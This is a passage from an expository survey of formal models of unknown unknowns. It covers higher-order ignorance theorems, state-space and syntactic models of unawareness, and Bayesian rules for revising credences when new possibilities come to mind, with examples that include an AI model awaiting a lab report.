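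The problem arises for belief as well as knowledge. Fine points out that the argument still works if we replace axiom T with the weaker requirement of consistency. So if an agent has consistent beliefs, and believes that it believes whatever it believes, it cannot believe that it is undecided about whether it is undecided about p.

A more radical option is to deny that whoever knows a conjunction knows both halves. Fan (2026), in *Fitchean Ignorance and First-order Ignorance*, uses models without arrows, in which each world comes with a collection of propositions that the agent knows there, but not necessarily everything that follows from them. In S4, all higher-order ignorance reduces to second-order ignorance, but this does not hold in any of the resulting logics. In the most general models, even Fitch's proof fails, because an agent can know "q, and I do not know that q" without knowing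 q. This is a serious drawback, since such an agent cannot infer half of a sentence it knows. Dropping the principle about conjunctions may also not be enough, because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson and Mark Jago have found versions of Fitch's paradox that do not use it.

### Two standards of knowledge

In earlier work, Fan kept the arrows but used two sets of them, because some of Fine's results become trivial with only one. The first set determines whether the agent is ignorant whether p, and the second determines whether the agent knows that it is ignorant. The second set contains all the arrows in the first and possibly more, so it sets a stricter standard for knowledge.

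Suppose the assistant correctly takes for granted that the laboratory has not reported. In every world it takes seriously, it is ignorant of whether the patient has malaria, so by the lenient standard it has no second-order ignorance. By the strict standard, it must also consider a world where a report has come in and it knows the answer, so it does not know that it is ignorant. The assistant therefore has unrecognised ignorance without second-order ignorance, and step 3 of Fine's proof fails.

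Fan proves that the impossibility results still hold after this change. If both sets of arrows satisfy the conditions for S4, no agent can know, by the strict standard, that it has unrecognised or second-order ignorance. The results about subject matters also hold. Fitch's proof again works for unrecognised ignorance, and it needs only axiom T for the strict standard. Fine's equivalence therefore depends on stronger assumptions than the impossibility does.

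### Asserting what you cannot know

In *We Don't Know We Don't Know*, Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen and three co-authors reply to Fine that an assertion of unrecognised ignorance can be justified even though it cannot express knowledge. Their logic has one operator for what the agent knows and another for what has a proof. An assertion is justified if a proof of it exists, even if no one ever finds it. The two operators are connected only loosely, by the rule that if something has a proof, the agent does not know it to be false. So there can be a proof that an agent is ignorant of whether p is true and does not know that it is ignorant.

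Pietarinen and his co-authors admit that it would be puzzling for one person to have both a proof of something and a proof that they did not know it. They therefore attribute the assertion to an idealised subject and the ignorance to an ordinary inquirer. But this makes their reply compatible with Fine's theorem, which is about what the ignorant agent itself can know. They go too far in calling Fine's result an artefact of his formal system, because step 4 also holds for their own knowledge operator.

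Their examples also seem to be known unknowns rather than unknown unknowns. They quote the neuroscientist Stuart Firestein, who says that strategies from research on vision and hearing do not work for smell, and that researchers have no idea what strategy the brain uses instead. Scientists need to be able to say such things, but Firestein could not have described this gap without recognising it.

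### Probabilities and outside observers

The theorems concern all-or-nothing attitudes, so they allow an agent to think it *likely* that it has unrecognised ignorance. Suppose the assistant with no message gives credence 0.3 to the world with malaria and 0.7 to the world where the message arrived. Its ignorance is unrecognised only in the world with malaria, so it also gives credence 0.3 to having unrecognised ignorance.

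Over many questions, this credence can come close to 1. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 independent questions and gives credence 0.01 to having unrecognised ignorance about each one. Its credence that it has unrecognised ignorance about at least one of them is then above 0.9999, even though Fine's theorem about subject matters implies that it cannot *know* this.

However, the assistant can have this credence in its own unrecognised ignorance only if it does not know exactly what its credences are. If the message had arrived, the assistant would have known that the patient did not have malaria, so its credence in malaria would have been 0. An assistant that could inspect its own credences would see the 0.3, infer that no message had arrived and conclude that the patient had malaria. A developer who estimates the same probability from the assistant's past cases does not have this problem.

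An outside observer can also know for certain that an agent has not recognised its own ignorance, even without knowing the answer to the agent's question. Suppose the sample may have been lost on its way to the laboratory, so silence no longer implies malaria. A doctor phones and learns that the sample never arrived. She does not know whether the patient has malaria, but she knows the assistant does not know either. If she also knows that the software never checks for missing messages, she knows the assistant has not noticed its ignorance. Once she tells the assistant, it has a known unknown, and it can know that it had not noticed its ignorance until then.

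## How can a model represent a possibility the agent has never thought of?

The assistant waiting for a laboratory message at least has the concept of malaria. A doctor in the 1940s had no concept of AIDS, so the disease was an unknown unknown for her in the sense of unawareness.

Economists study unawareness because people cannot write contracts to cover events they do not foresee. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a man who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he has planned. It would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know about the regulations, so he violates negative introspection (axiom 5). Dekel and colleagues proved that dropping this axiom is not enough to model unawareness, as several economists had hoped it would be.

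### Watson and the silent animals

Their main example varies a Sherlock Holmes story. The dog barks if a person breaks into the house at night, and the cat howls if a strange dog gets in. Holmes and Watson both learn that neither animal made a sound. Holmes infers that there was no intruder, but Watson infers nothing.

| State | What happens | States Watson cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| a | A person breaks in and the dog barks | P(a) = {a} |
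| b | A dog gets in and the cat howls | P(b) = {b} |
| c | There is no intruder and no sound | P(c) = {a, b, c} |

Economists usually call possible worlds *states*, and they call a set of states an *event*. The event {a}, for example, is that a person breaks in. Write Ω for the set of all states, ¬E for the states outside E, and K(E) for the states where Watson knows E. He knows E at a state if E contains every state he cannot rule out there, which is the old rule for K with sets in place of arrows. We can now work out where he fails to notice his ignorance about {a}:

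1. K({a}) = {a}, because he knows that a person has broken in only when the dog barks.
2. ¬K({a}) = {b, c}, so these are the states where he does not know it.
3. K¬K({a}) = {b}. When the cat howls, he knows that he is in b, so he knows that he does not know {a}. At c he cannot rule out a, where he would know it.
4. ¬K¬K({a}) = {a, c}, so these are the states where he does not know that he does not know it.

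Only c is in both {b, c} and {a, c}, so at c Watson does not know that a person has broken in, and he does not know that he does not know. Repeating the step gives {b, c} and {a, c} alternately, so at c he lacks knowledge at every level. This looks like unawareness, so let U(E) be the set of states where he lacks knowledge of E at every level. Then U({a}) = {c}.

At c, Watson is unaware of a human intruder but aware of being unaware of one. The event that he is unaware of {a} is {c}. He never knows {c}, because even at c he cannot rule out the other states. Since this is true at every state, he always knows that he does not know {c}. Knowing this counts as being aware of {c}, so he is never unaware of it, and UU({a}) = U({c}) = ∅, the empty set.

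Dekel and colleagues accept that people can know there is *something* they are unaware of, but they find it unreasonable that Watson should be aware of exactly which event it is. The table shows another reason for doubt. At c, Watson considers state a possible, so he seems to have thought of a human intruder.

### The impossibility theorem

Another definition of unawareness might avoid this result, so Dekel and colleagues leave the term undefined and require only that it satisfy three axioms. The symbol ⊆ means "lies inside".

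| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | An agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they do not know it | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) |
| KU introspection | An agent never knows that they are unaware of E | KU(E) = ∅ |
| AU introspection | An agent who is unaware of E is unaware of being unaware of it | U(E) ⊆ UU(E) |

Watson satisfies plausibility and KU introspection but not AU introspection. The theorem shows that no other choice of U would do better. It uses *necessitation*, K(Ω) = Ω, which means the agent always knows the event that contains every state, the event expressed by a tautology such as "either someone broke in or nobody did". Any agent whose knowledge comes from sets like P(a), P(b) and P(c) satisfies necessitation.

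1. U(E) ⊆ UU(E), by AU introspection.
2. UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E), by plausibility applied to the event U(E).
3. ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω). By KU introspection there is no state where the agent knows U(E), so ¬KU(E) is the whole of Ω.
4. ¬K(Ω) = ∅, by necessitation.

So U(E) is empty for every event E, and the agent is never unaware of anything.

Giving up necessitation does not help if K still obeys *monotonicity*, the principle that an agent who knows E also knows every event that contains E. Steps 1 to 3 still show that an agent who is unaware of something does not know Ω. Since Ω contains every event, monotonicity then implies that the agent knows no event. For example, a man who overlooked the driveway regulations would not know that he was having a house built.

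Dekel and colleagues also consider dropping both principles. They alter Watson's knowledge so that at c he knows {a, c} but not Ω, and they find a U that satisfies all three axioms without being empty. But at c this Watson is aware of {a} and still does not know Ω, which is trivially true. Someone who is aware of burglars should know that if there is a burglar, there is a burglar. If awareness of any event brings knowledge of such trivial truths, the problem returns in a new form, because an agent who is unaware of one event is then unaware of every event and knows nothing.

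They trace the problem to two assumptions of the standard model. The first, *real states*, is that every sentence is either true or false at every state. The second, *event sufficiency*, is that if two sentences are true at exactly the same states, the agent knows both or neither and is aware of both or neither. Under both assumptions, the same states have to describe how the world might be and how the agent thinks it might be. The man with the driveway should consider only states where the question of regulations does not come up, but the standard model has no such states.

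### Attempts to keep the standard model

The proof requires the three axioms to hold at every state, which Fritz and Lederman (2015) see no reason to accept in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*. Modellers often include a state only to describe what an agent cannot rule out. For example, a model of a game whose players are rational but doubt each other's rationality needs states with irrational players, although nobody uses the model to predict what irrational players do. Dekel and colleagues themselves suggest adding states where "p or not-p" fails. Fritz and Lederman ask why the awareness axioms should have to hold at states where the laws of logic fail.

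Their counterexample has three states and can be retold as a story about Watson. The retelling keeps P as it was but specifies his awareness separately. At a and c he is unaware of the events {a} and {a, c} and aware of all others, and at b he is aware of everything. The event that he is unaware of {a} is now {a, c}. At c, which we take to be the actual state, he is unaware of {a, c} too and does not know it, so KU introspection holds there. The other two axioms also hold at c. Step 3 of the proof fails, because ¬KU({a}) is now {b, c} instead of Ω. Oddly, at a Watson knows that a person has broken in even though he is unaware of that possibility. But a is in the model only to describe what he cannot rule out at c.

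Fritz and Lederman then give an impossibility proof of their own, which does not depend on what happens at other states. Suppose that whoever is aware of not-p is aware of p, and that whoever is aware of "p and q" is aware of each half. Take an agent who is aware of some event E:

1. E is the same event as E ∩ Ω, so the agent is aware of Ω.
2. Ω is the negation of ∅, so the agent is aware of ∅.
3. For any event F, ∅ is the same event as ∅ ∩ F, so the agent is aware of F.

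An agent who is aware of anything is therefore aware of everything. Whether this matters depends on what "aware" means, and Fritz and Lederman distinguish three senses:

- *Attending* to something. In the original Holmes story, Inspector Gregory pays no attention to the dog's silence, though he understands perfectly well when Holmes mentions it.
- *Having the concepts* to think of something. A person who has never come across a computer cannot think about the price of computers.
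- *Being able to process* a sentence. Gregory could have all the concepts in an extremely long sentence about the dog and still be unable to work out what it means.

Fritz and Lederman reject the principle about conjunctions for attention and for concepts. "There is a sheep and there is no sheep" is true at no state, and neither is "there is a black hole and there is no black hole", so in a standard model the two sentences express the same event, ∅. A person can think of that event using the concept of a sheep without having the concept of a black hole. Fritz and Lederman concede that the principle may well hold for processing, in which case standard models would not be adequate. They also doubt that the plausibility principle is right for attention, because it implies that people know only what they are attending to. Most people know that there are more than four stars without having the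 number of stars in mind.

This defence seems to work better for attention than for missing concepts. It implies that the doctor in the 1940s was aware of the event that her patient either had AIDS or did not, because that event is Ω. Fritz and Lederman can reply that she was aware of it under another description, such as "it is raining or it is not". Anyone who thinks she was still missing something will want awareness to apply to sentences or concepts rather than to sets of states.

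Alex Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that any agent who is unaware of something violates necessitation, so the theorem cannot assume it. Watson is a counterexample, since he is unaware of {a} at state c (U({a}) = {c}) but still satisfies necessitation (K(Ω) = Ω). Rathke's proof starts from the fact that negative introspection implies necessitation and wrongly infers that necessitation fails whenever negative introspection does.

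In *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2024) instead assumes that P is empty at a state where the agent is unaware. Under the standard rule, the agent would then know every event, because the empty set is a subset of every event. Rathke concedes that the rule has to change, and adds the condition that an agent knows something only at states where P is not empty. Necessitation then holds only at those states, and step 4 of the proof no longer yields ∅.

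But where P is empty, the agent knows nothing and is unaware of every event, which is the trivial case Dekel and colleagues had already allowed. Rathke's model also allows states like Watson's c, where the agent is unaware of only some events, and he accepts that AU introspection fails there. Neither version describes a man who overlooks the regulations, knows he is having a house built and satisfies all three axioms.

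### Awareness as a list of sentences

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had already published a model without event sufficiency in 1988. *Awareness*, a survey by Schipper (2014), illustrates it with two people who might trade shares in a firm. Each share is worth $100. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower its value by $20, and the potential buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither knows whether the event they have in mind will happen. Each is unaware of the other's event, and each knows that the other is unaware of their own.

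Let l be "the lawsuit happens" and n be "the innovation happens". The model has four states, one for each combination, and neither person can rule out any of them. Each person also has a list of the sentences they are aware of. The owner's list contains every sentence whose only basic sentence is l, and the buyer's list contains every sentence whose only basic sentence is n.

K keeps its usual meaning, but Fagin and Halpern call it *implicit knowledge*. If A stands for "is aware that" or "is aware of", *explicit knowledge* X requires both:

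Xp = Kp ∧ Ap

The sentences "l or not-l" and "n or not-n" are both true at all four states, so the owner implicitly knows both. He explicitly knows only "l or not-l", because n is not on his list. This difference violates event sufficiency. He also explicitly knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, since this is true at every state and the sentence mentions only l. He cannot explicitly know that he is unaware of the innovation, because that sentence mentions n.

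The modeller can make the lists as irregular as they like. Schipper suggests using them to model people who read search results from the top and stop early, so that their awareness depends on the order of the results. But he finds it hard to make sense of implicit knowledge when the agent lacks the concepts, as if Isaac Newton had known the theory of relativity without being aware of it. The model also describes the situation from outside, so the buyer would learn about the lawsuit by seeing it.

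Implicit knowledge leads to another problem, which *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) shows with a geometry exam. A student has to say whether an angle measures 30 degrees. She has learned every fact the proof requires, but she is unaware of one of them, the rule that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles. The answer follows from what she has learned, so she implicitly knows that the angle is 30 degrees. She is also aware of this claim, since the question mentions it. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, she therefore explicitly knows the answer, although she cannot work it out.

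In Kubono and Tojo's solution, the student cannot tell apart two states that differ only in sentences she is unaware of. Her explicit knowledge depends on which states a chain of steps can reach from the actual state. Each step leads to a state that she cannot tell apart from the previous one, either because they differ only in such sentences or because her implicit knowledge does not rule it out. She explicitly knows p if she is aware of p and p is true at every state that such a chain can reach.

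In the exam, one move leads to a state that differs only in an intermediate result she has not thought of. At that state she would not know the answer even implicitly, so another move leads to a state where the angle is not 30 degrees. She therefore does not explicitly know that the angle is 30 degrees.

On this definition, explicit knowledge still implies implicit knowledge and awareness, but having both is no longer enough for explicit knowledge. The two definitions agree for an agent who is aware of every basic sentence. Kubono and Tojo also prove that the version of Fagin and Halpern's logic in which awareness depends only on basic sentences can be translated into their own. They do not try to model limited reasoning, such as that of a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate.

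Kubono and Tojo's new definition may be too strict, though. Suppose a nurse reads on a working thermometer that a patient has a fever, and it has never occurred to her that the battery could fail. She cannot distinguish the actual state from one in which the patient has the same fever but the battery is dead. In that second state she would not know whether the patient had a fever, so under the definition she does not explicitly know it in the actual state either. An agent lacks explicit knowledge of a fact whenever knowing it depends on something she has not thought of, whether or not she needed to reason about that thing.

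### Richer and poorer vocabularies

Another way to avoid the theorem is to give up real states. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) use several sets of states, called spaces, each with its own vocabulary. The share-trading example needs four spaces.

| Vocabulary | States | Whose view it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit and innovation | (n, l), (n, not-l), (not-n, l), (not-n, not-l) | An outside analyst's |
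| Lawsuit only | l, not-l | The owner's |
| Innovation only | n, not-n | The buyer's |
| Neither | One blank state | The view that each attributes to the other |

The spaces form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two vocabularies have a smallest one containing both and a largest one contained in both. Deleting a word from a description gives a description in a poorer space, so deleting the innovation from (n, l) leaves l.

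At every state in the richest space, the owner considers the two states in the lawsuit-only space possible. At each of those, the buyer considers only the blank state possible. The model thus represents the owner as knowing that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. In general, agents are aware of an event if it can be expressed in the vocabulary of the states they consider possible.

The event that the lawsuit happens contains the state l and the two states in the richest space where l is true. Its negation contains not-l and the two states in the richest space where l is false. The other three of the nine states (n, not-n and the blank state) are in neither, because their vocabulary does not include the lawsuit.

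Heifetz and colleagues show that all three axioms hold in their model, and going through the impossibility proof shows why it does not rule out unawareness there. Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of E, but this statement makes sense only at states that can express E. At step 3, therefore, ¬KU(E) is the set of states whose vocabulary can express E, not the set of all states. Agents know this event only if they are aware of E, so ¬K¬KU(E) is U(E) rather than ∅, and the proof shows only that U(E) is a subset of itself.

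This kind of unawareness can affect whether people trade. According to well-known theorems in economics, people will not trade purely because they have different information if everyone's rationality is common knowledge. Heifetz and colleagues show that with unawareness, speculative trade is possible even between rational agents who know what they know and are never certain of anything false. In their example, a buyer offers $100 a share. The owner thinks a share is worth $80 or $100 and is willing to sell, while the buyer thinks it is worth $100 or $120 and is willing to buy.

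Schipper reports that lists and lattices can describe the same situations if agents are aware of a sentence exactly when they are aware of every basic sentence in it, and if they know what they are aware of. A sentence about the lawsuit has no truth value at the blank state, so "valid" can be defined either as true at every state or as false at none. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, trace most of the differences between the lattice model and its rivals to the choice between these definitions.

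The lattice model cannot represent the assistant in the silent laboratory, because agents in the model always recognise their ignorance about anything they are aware of, and the assistant is aware of malaria. To represent the assistant, a modeller has to relax the conditions on what agents consider possible. Schipper describes work that does this.

### Knowing that you have missed something

People often know that there is something they are unaware of. A family doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist knows that the specialist is aware of useful things that she is not. She cannot say what they are, because if she could, she would be aware of them.

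A finite list does not help her to express this, just as it did not help in Fine's theorem about unrecognised ignorance. To know explicitly "I am unaware of this treatment or of that one", she would have to be aware of both treatments. Halpern and Rêgo (2018), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, a paper that first appeared in 2006, therefore add quantifiers to Fagin and Halpern's logic. The following two formulas look alike but mean different things:

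- X(∃x ¬Ax): the doctor explicitly knows that there is some sentence she is unaware of.
- ∃x X(¬Ax): there is some sentence such that the doctor explicitly knows that she is unaware of it.

The first can be true of her because it names no treatment, so she can be aware of the whole formula without being aware of any sentence that makes it true. If being aware of a sentence requires being aware of its parts, the second cannot be true.

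The variable x ranges over sentences, because awareness in this logic depends on wording. Halpern and Rêgo restrict x to sentences without quantifiers, because otherwise the truth of "every sentence is true" would depend on the truth of every sentence, including itself.

In their example, an investor and a broker are both aware that the stock market will probably rise tomorrow, but only the broker is aware that Amazon is about to announce a huge increase in earnings. The investor's list omits the announcement but includes the sentence "there is something that the broker is aware of and I am not". This sentence is true at the only state in the model, so the investor explicitly knows it.

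Halpern and Rêgo themselves later pointed out a defect in this logic. If agents know what they are aware of, an agent's list is the same at every state she cannot rule out, and in this logic the language is the same at every state too. So her list covers the whole language either at all of these states or at none of them. A doctor therefore always knows whether there is something she is unaware of, and cannot wonder whether she has thought of everything.

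Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, remove the defect by giving each state its own language. Suppose the doctor is aware of p and no other basic sentence. She cannot rule out a state whose language contains only p, where she is aware of everything, or one whose language also contains q, where she is unaware of q. She is therefore uncertain whether she has missed anything.

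The agent can consider a state possible even when its description contains q, a sentence she is unaware of. Halpern and Rêgo explain that q is only a label for "something I have not thought of". Swapping q with another such label, r, throughout the model would not change what she knows. The number of labels does matter, because being unaware of two things is different from being unaware of one.

Once each state has its own language, the lists are unnecessary, provided that any basic sentence the agent is unaware of is missing from the language of some state she cannot rule out. She is then aware of p exactly when she knows "p or not-p", because this sentence has a truth value only at states whose language contains p. Under the standard conditions on knowledge, the part of the logic without quantifiers has the same axioms as the lattice model.

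Quantifiers can also be added to the other models. Schipper's preliminary draft *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (2022) adds them to the lattice and keeps both KU and AU introspection. In his illustration, a German hears an Inuit say that "muruaneq" fell today. He cannot tell that the word means a kind of soft, deep snow, but he realises that there is something he has not grasped. Fritz and Lederman obtain a similar result within the standard model. In their four-state example, an agent is unaware of something at every state, so she knows that she is unaware of something. But there is no event that she is unaware of at every state she considers possible, so there is no event that she knows she is unaware of.

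An agent may even have detailed information about something it is unaware of. For example, Halpern and Rêgo want their logic to allow an agent to know that a colleague knows a truth the agent has never thought of. Similarly, doctors who see several patients with the same unexplained fever can talk about "whatever is causing this" long before they have a theory of the cause. Once they know enough to name it, a new word enters their language. Halpern and Rêgo leave that change for future research. Their logic has no credences, and it also leaves open how beliefs should shift when the language changes.

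## How can probabilities allow for possibilities nobody has listed?

When doctors first name a possible cause of an unexplained fever, they have to decide how much credence to give it, and standard probability theory has no rule for this. The unknown unknowns here are again possibilities the agent is unaware of.

A probability function divides a total credence of 1 among a list of possibilities that exclude one another and together cover every case. Suppose your local cinema is showing a foreign film tonight, and you have credence 2/3 that it is German and 1/3 that it is French. Then it occurs to you that the film could be Spanish. Your credences already add up to 1, so a Spanish film gets 0 unless you lower the other two.

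Bayesians normally revise credences by *conditioning*. When you learn that E is true, your new credence in A is your old credence in "A and E" divided by your old credence in E:

P_E(A) = P(A ∧ E) / P(E)

Conditioning can remove possibilities from the list but cannot add any, so it cannot help with the Spanish film. "The film is Spanish, and E" is never more probable than "the film is Spanish", so if the second has credence 0, the first does too, whatever E is. As Romanovskiy (2022) describes in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, if physicists had to give general relativity credence 0 when Einstein introduced it, no observation could ever have raised that figure.

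Having credence 0 in something also differs from never having thought of it. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that someone who gives an event probability 0 is certain it will not happen and would bet everything she owns against it. Someone unaware of the event cannot consider the bet.

### Refinement, expansion and a rule for both

Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* uses a trip to the cinema to distinguish two ways awareness can grow. At first you consider that the film could be in French or German and could be a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities.

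- *Refinement* splits old possibilities. You realise that your French and German are poor, so it matters whether the dialogue is easy or difficult. "French thriller" becomes "French thriller with easy dialogue" and "French thriller with difficult dialogue", and the four possibilities become eight.
- *Expansion* adds possibilities that the old list left out. You realise that the film could be a drama, which adds "French drama" and "German drama". Thinking of a third language is also an expansion.

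Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a working paper that they published in 2013, propose the same rule for both. When awareness grows, the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. If P is your credence before the change and P⁺ your credence after it, then for any two incompatible old possibilities A and B with positive credence:

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

In the example, German must remain twice as likely as French:

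| | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before you think of Spanish | 0.67 | 0.33 | Not on the list |
| After, if Spanish receives 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After, if Spanish receives 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Steele and Stefánsson restrict the rule to basic propositions such as "German", because it would fail for negations. "Not German" had credence 0.33 before the change but has 0.40 in the second row, because it now includes Spanish.

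The name makes sense if you run the change backwards. If you start from the second row and learn that the film is not Spanish, conditioning divides 0.60 and 0.30 by 0.90, which gives the original 2/3 and 1/3.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. They assume that a discovery does not change your preference between options that have the same result in all the new cases. Suppose you care only about the average payout, and you are indifferent between a ticket that pays €10 if the film is German and one that pays €20 if it is French. You then discover that the film could be Spanish, in which case neither ticket pays anything. You should still be indifferent, so German is still twice as likely as French.

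This argument does not determine whether Spanish should get 0.10 or 0.70. Karni and Vierø accept this, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine anyone's starting credences either. In both cases, an observer can work out the numbers from the person's choices. The comparison is fair, but an ordinary Bayesian picks starting credences only once, whereas a reverse Bayesian needs a new number after every discovery.

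### Keeping some credence in reserve

You could instead include a *catch-all*, the proposition "something not on my list". Suppose you start with 0.60 for German, 0.30 for French and 0.10 for "some other language". When you think of Spanish, you might give it 0.07 and keep 0.03 for languages you still have not thought of. The probabilities of German and French do not change. Adding Spanish is now a refinement rather than an expansion, because "some other language" already included it.

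According to Romanovskiy, the philosopher John Earman objected that each newly discovered possibility leaves less of the reserved credence for later ones. If each takes half of what remains of the original 0.10, the fifth starts with a credence of about 0.003.

The main complaint, however, is that nobody can say how likely the evidence is under the catch-all, "something else". Suppose you learn that tonight's film lasts more than three hours, and you think that one in ten German films and one in ten French films are that long. To update on this, you also need the probability that a film in some other language is that long. If that probability is 0.01, your credence in the catch-all falls from 0.10 to about 0.01. If it is 0.9, your credence rises to 0.50. But you have no idea which languages you are missing, so it is hard to see how you could choose between these figures.

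The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of such probabilities. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn respond by giving the catch-all an indefinite credence, or none at all. They can still compare the explicit hypotheses, just as you can still say that German is twice as likely as French. Romanovskiy defends this approach but argues that nobody has shown that a rational agent must always include a catch-all.

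Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that the catch-all is well defined. "Everything except what I have listed" seems to require subtracting the list from a universal set of possibilities, which an agent with limited awareness has no access to. They admit that people can have credences in vague propositions, including ones that look like catch-alls, but they deny that rationality clearly requires it. In their own model, when an agent's awareness grows, a new set of possibilities replaces the whole old set. This approach is related to the lattices of state spaces that economists use.

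### De Canson's defence

De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesianism can handle new possibilities without any such change. By "orthodox" she means that credences are probabilities, that agents revise them by conditioning, and that the full set of possibilities represents what is necessarily true. What is necessary does not change, so the set can never expand. Growth in awareness must therefore always refine the existing possibilities, and an agent whose list is incomplete needs a catch-all.

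In her main example, a person who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. Critics of the catch-all would argue that the recipient does not know what "something else" might be, so cannot tell how it relates to the evidence and has no basis for a credence in it.

De Canson replies that people can know a lot about a possibility without being able to describe it. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, the recipient may have good reason to think the book is neither a novel nor poetry. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may be confident that the true theory is one nobody has formulated yet. Familiar possibilities can also be hard to assess. The recipient knows what novels and poems are, but may have no idea which the friend is more likely to have chosen.

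She also argues that there is no sharp distinction between catch-alls and other propositions. Anyone who considers whether it will rain must also consider that it might not, and "not rain" covers whatever else the weather might do. On her view, when the recipient first hears of short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else still". Their awareness has grown because they can now distinguish possibilities they previously lumped together.

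De Canson refutes the claim that catch-alls are *always* defective, as she sets out to do. But her examples mostly show how to set an initial credence in "something else". Knowing that a friend likes experimental books helps less if you then learn that the parcel weighs two kilograms and have to say how likely that weight is for a book of an unknown kind. She allows that some catch-alls are hard to assess, and that catch-alls may even tend to be harder to assess than other propositions.

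Her view also has trouble with a recipient who is convinced that every book is either a novel or a collection of poems, and so has no "something else" to split. De Canson treats this as a case of an older problem, logical omniscience, because the person has mistaken a contingent claim for a necessary one. But this is also the most complete kind of unawareness, in which it has not occurred to the person that anything could be missing.

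### Betting on a surprise

Karni and Vierø's original theory is similarly limited because its agents always act as if their current list of possibilities is complete, however often they discover new ones. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) therefore adds an outcome x, meaning "none of the above", and shows how an observer could infer from an agent's choices how likely the agent thinks x is and how good or bad the agent expects it to be.

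One example is a choice between an old medicine and a newly approved one. Each may succeed, fail or have some effect that nobody has listed. Three outcomes for each medicine make nine combinations, only four of which consist entirely of listed outcomes.

An observer can measure a patient's credence in a surprise by offering a bet that wins a prize if either medicine has an unlisted effect. If the patient is indifferent between this bet and a lottery ticket with a 5% chance of the same prize, their credence is 0.05.

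The value of x is harder to find, because nobody can hand over an outcome that they cannot describe. Karni and Vierø allow only bets that someone could actually settle. A promise to deliver "whatever new effect turns up" can be settled only if one does, so the observer looks only at choices about those cases. Suppose success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, and that, if a surprise occurs, the patient would be indifferent between certain failure and an even chance of success or the unknown effect. Then the unknown effect must have a utility of −1, since the average of 1 and −1 is 0.

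This number measures how much the patient fears or welcomes the unknown, and it can change their decision. Suppose they believe the following:

| | Success | Failure | Unlisted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| New medicine | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The old medicine has an expected utility of 0.6. If u is the utility of the unlisted effect, the new one has an expected utility of 0.7 + 0.1u. The patient should take the new medicine if u is above −1 and the old one if u is below −1.

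Asking about unlisted effects could make the patient think of them, so Karni and Vierø also describe a test that does not mention them. An observer offers two bets, one on each medicine. Each bet gives the patient something as good as success if the medicine succeeds and something as bad as failure if it fails. For a patient who thinks only of success and failure, betting on a medicine is equivalent to taking it. If the patient prefers to bet on the new medicine but takes the old one, they must have something else in mind. That could be an unknown effect, but it could also be an ordinary side effect, such as nausea, that the observer forgot to list.

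After a discovery, combinations made up only of previously listed outcomes keep their relative probabilities, as in the original theory. But the agent's credence in further surprises may go up, go down or stay the same. Karni and Vierø point out that when explorers mapped new regions of the Earth, fewer remained to be found, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA made people realise how much more there was to learn.

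### When a new idea changes old credences

Steele and Stefánsson argue that learning of a new possibility can give you a good reason to change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. In one of their counterexamples, your partner says she has to work late, but you see her going into your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party for you, which had not occurred to you. You now find an affair less likely relative to the two of them being good friends.

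Suppose your credences were 0.8 for an affair and 0.2 for friendship, and you now give the party 0.5:

| | Affair | Friendship, no party | Friendship, party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 | 0.2 | Not considered |
| After | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

An affair was four times as likely as friendship, but friendship now has a total probability of 0.6 and is the more likely of the two. You have therefore broken the rule, although your reasoning looks sensible.

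A defender could reply that "they are just friends" used to mean "they are just friends and are not planning a party", and that an affair is still four times as likely as this narrower claim. Steele and Stefánsson find this reply ad hoc. From your point of view, you have been considering the same claim all along, and a rule that applies only after we reinterpret your beliefs is much less useful.

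The numbers do fit a weaker rule, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity. It requires your new credences, conditional on the old list being complete, to match your old ones. If you now learned that there was no party, you would go back to 0.8 and 0.2. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether an expansion can ever give someone good reason to break this rule.

They argue that a refinement can change your credences in possibilities you had already listed. In the cinema example, suppose you think a thriller and a comedy equally likely, then realise that the dialogue could be easy or difficult. You expect easy dialogue because you know the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and you associate easy dialogue with thrillers. If you have credence 0.8 in easy dialogue, and think a thriller has probability 0.7 if the dialogue is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult, your credence in a thriller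 rises from 0.5 to 0.62. Awareness Rigidity would require it to stay at 0.5, because a refinement adds nothing outside the old list.

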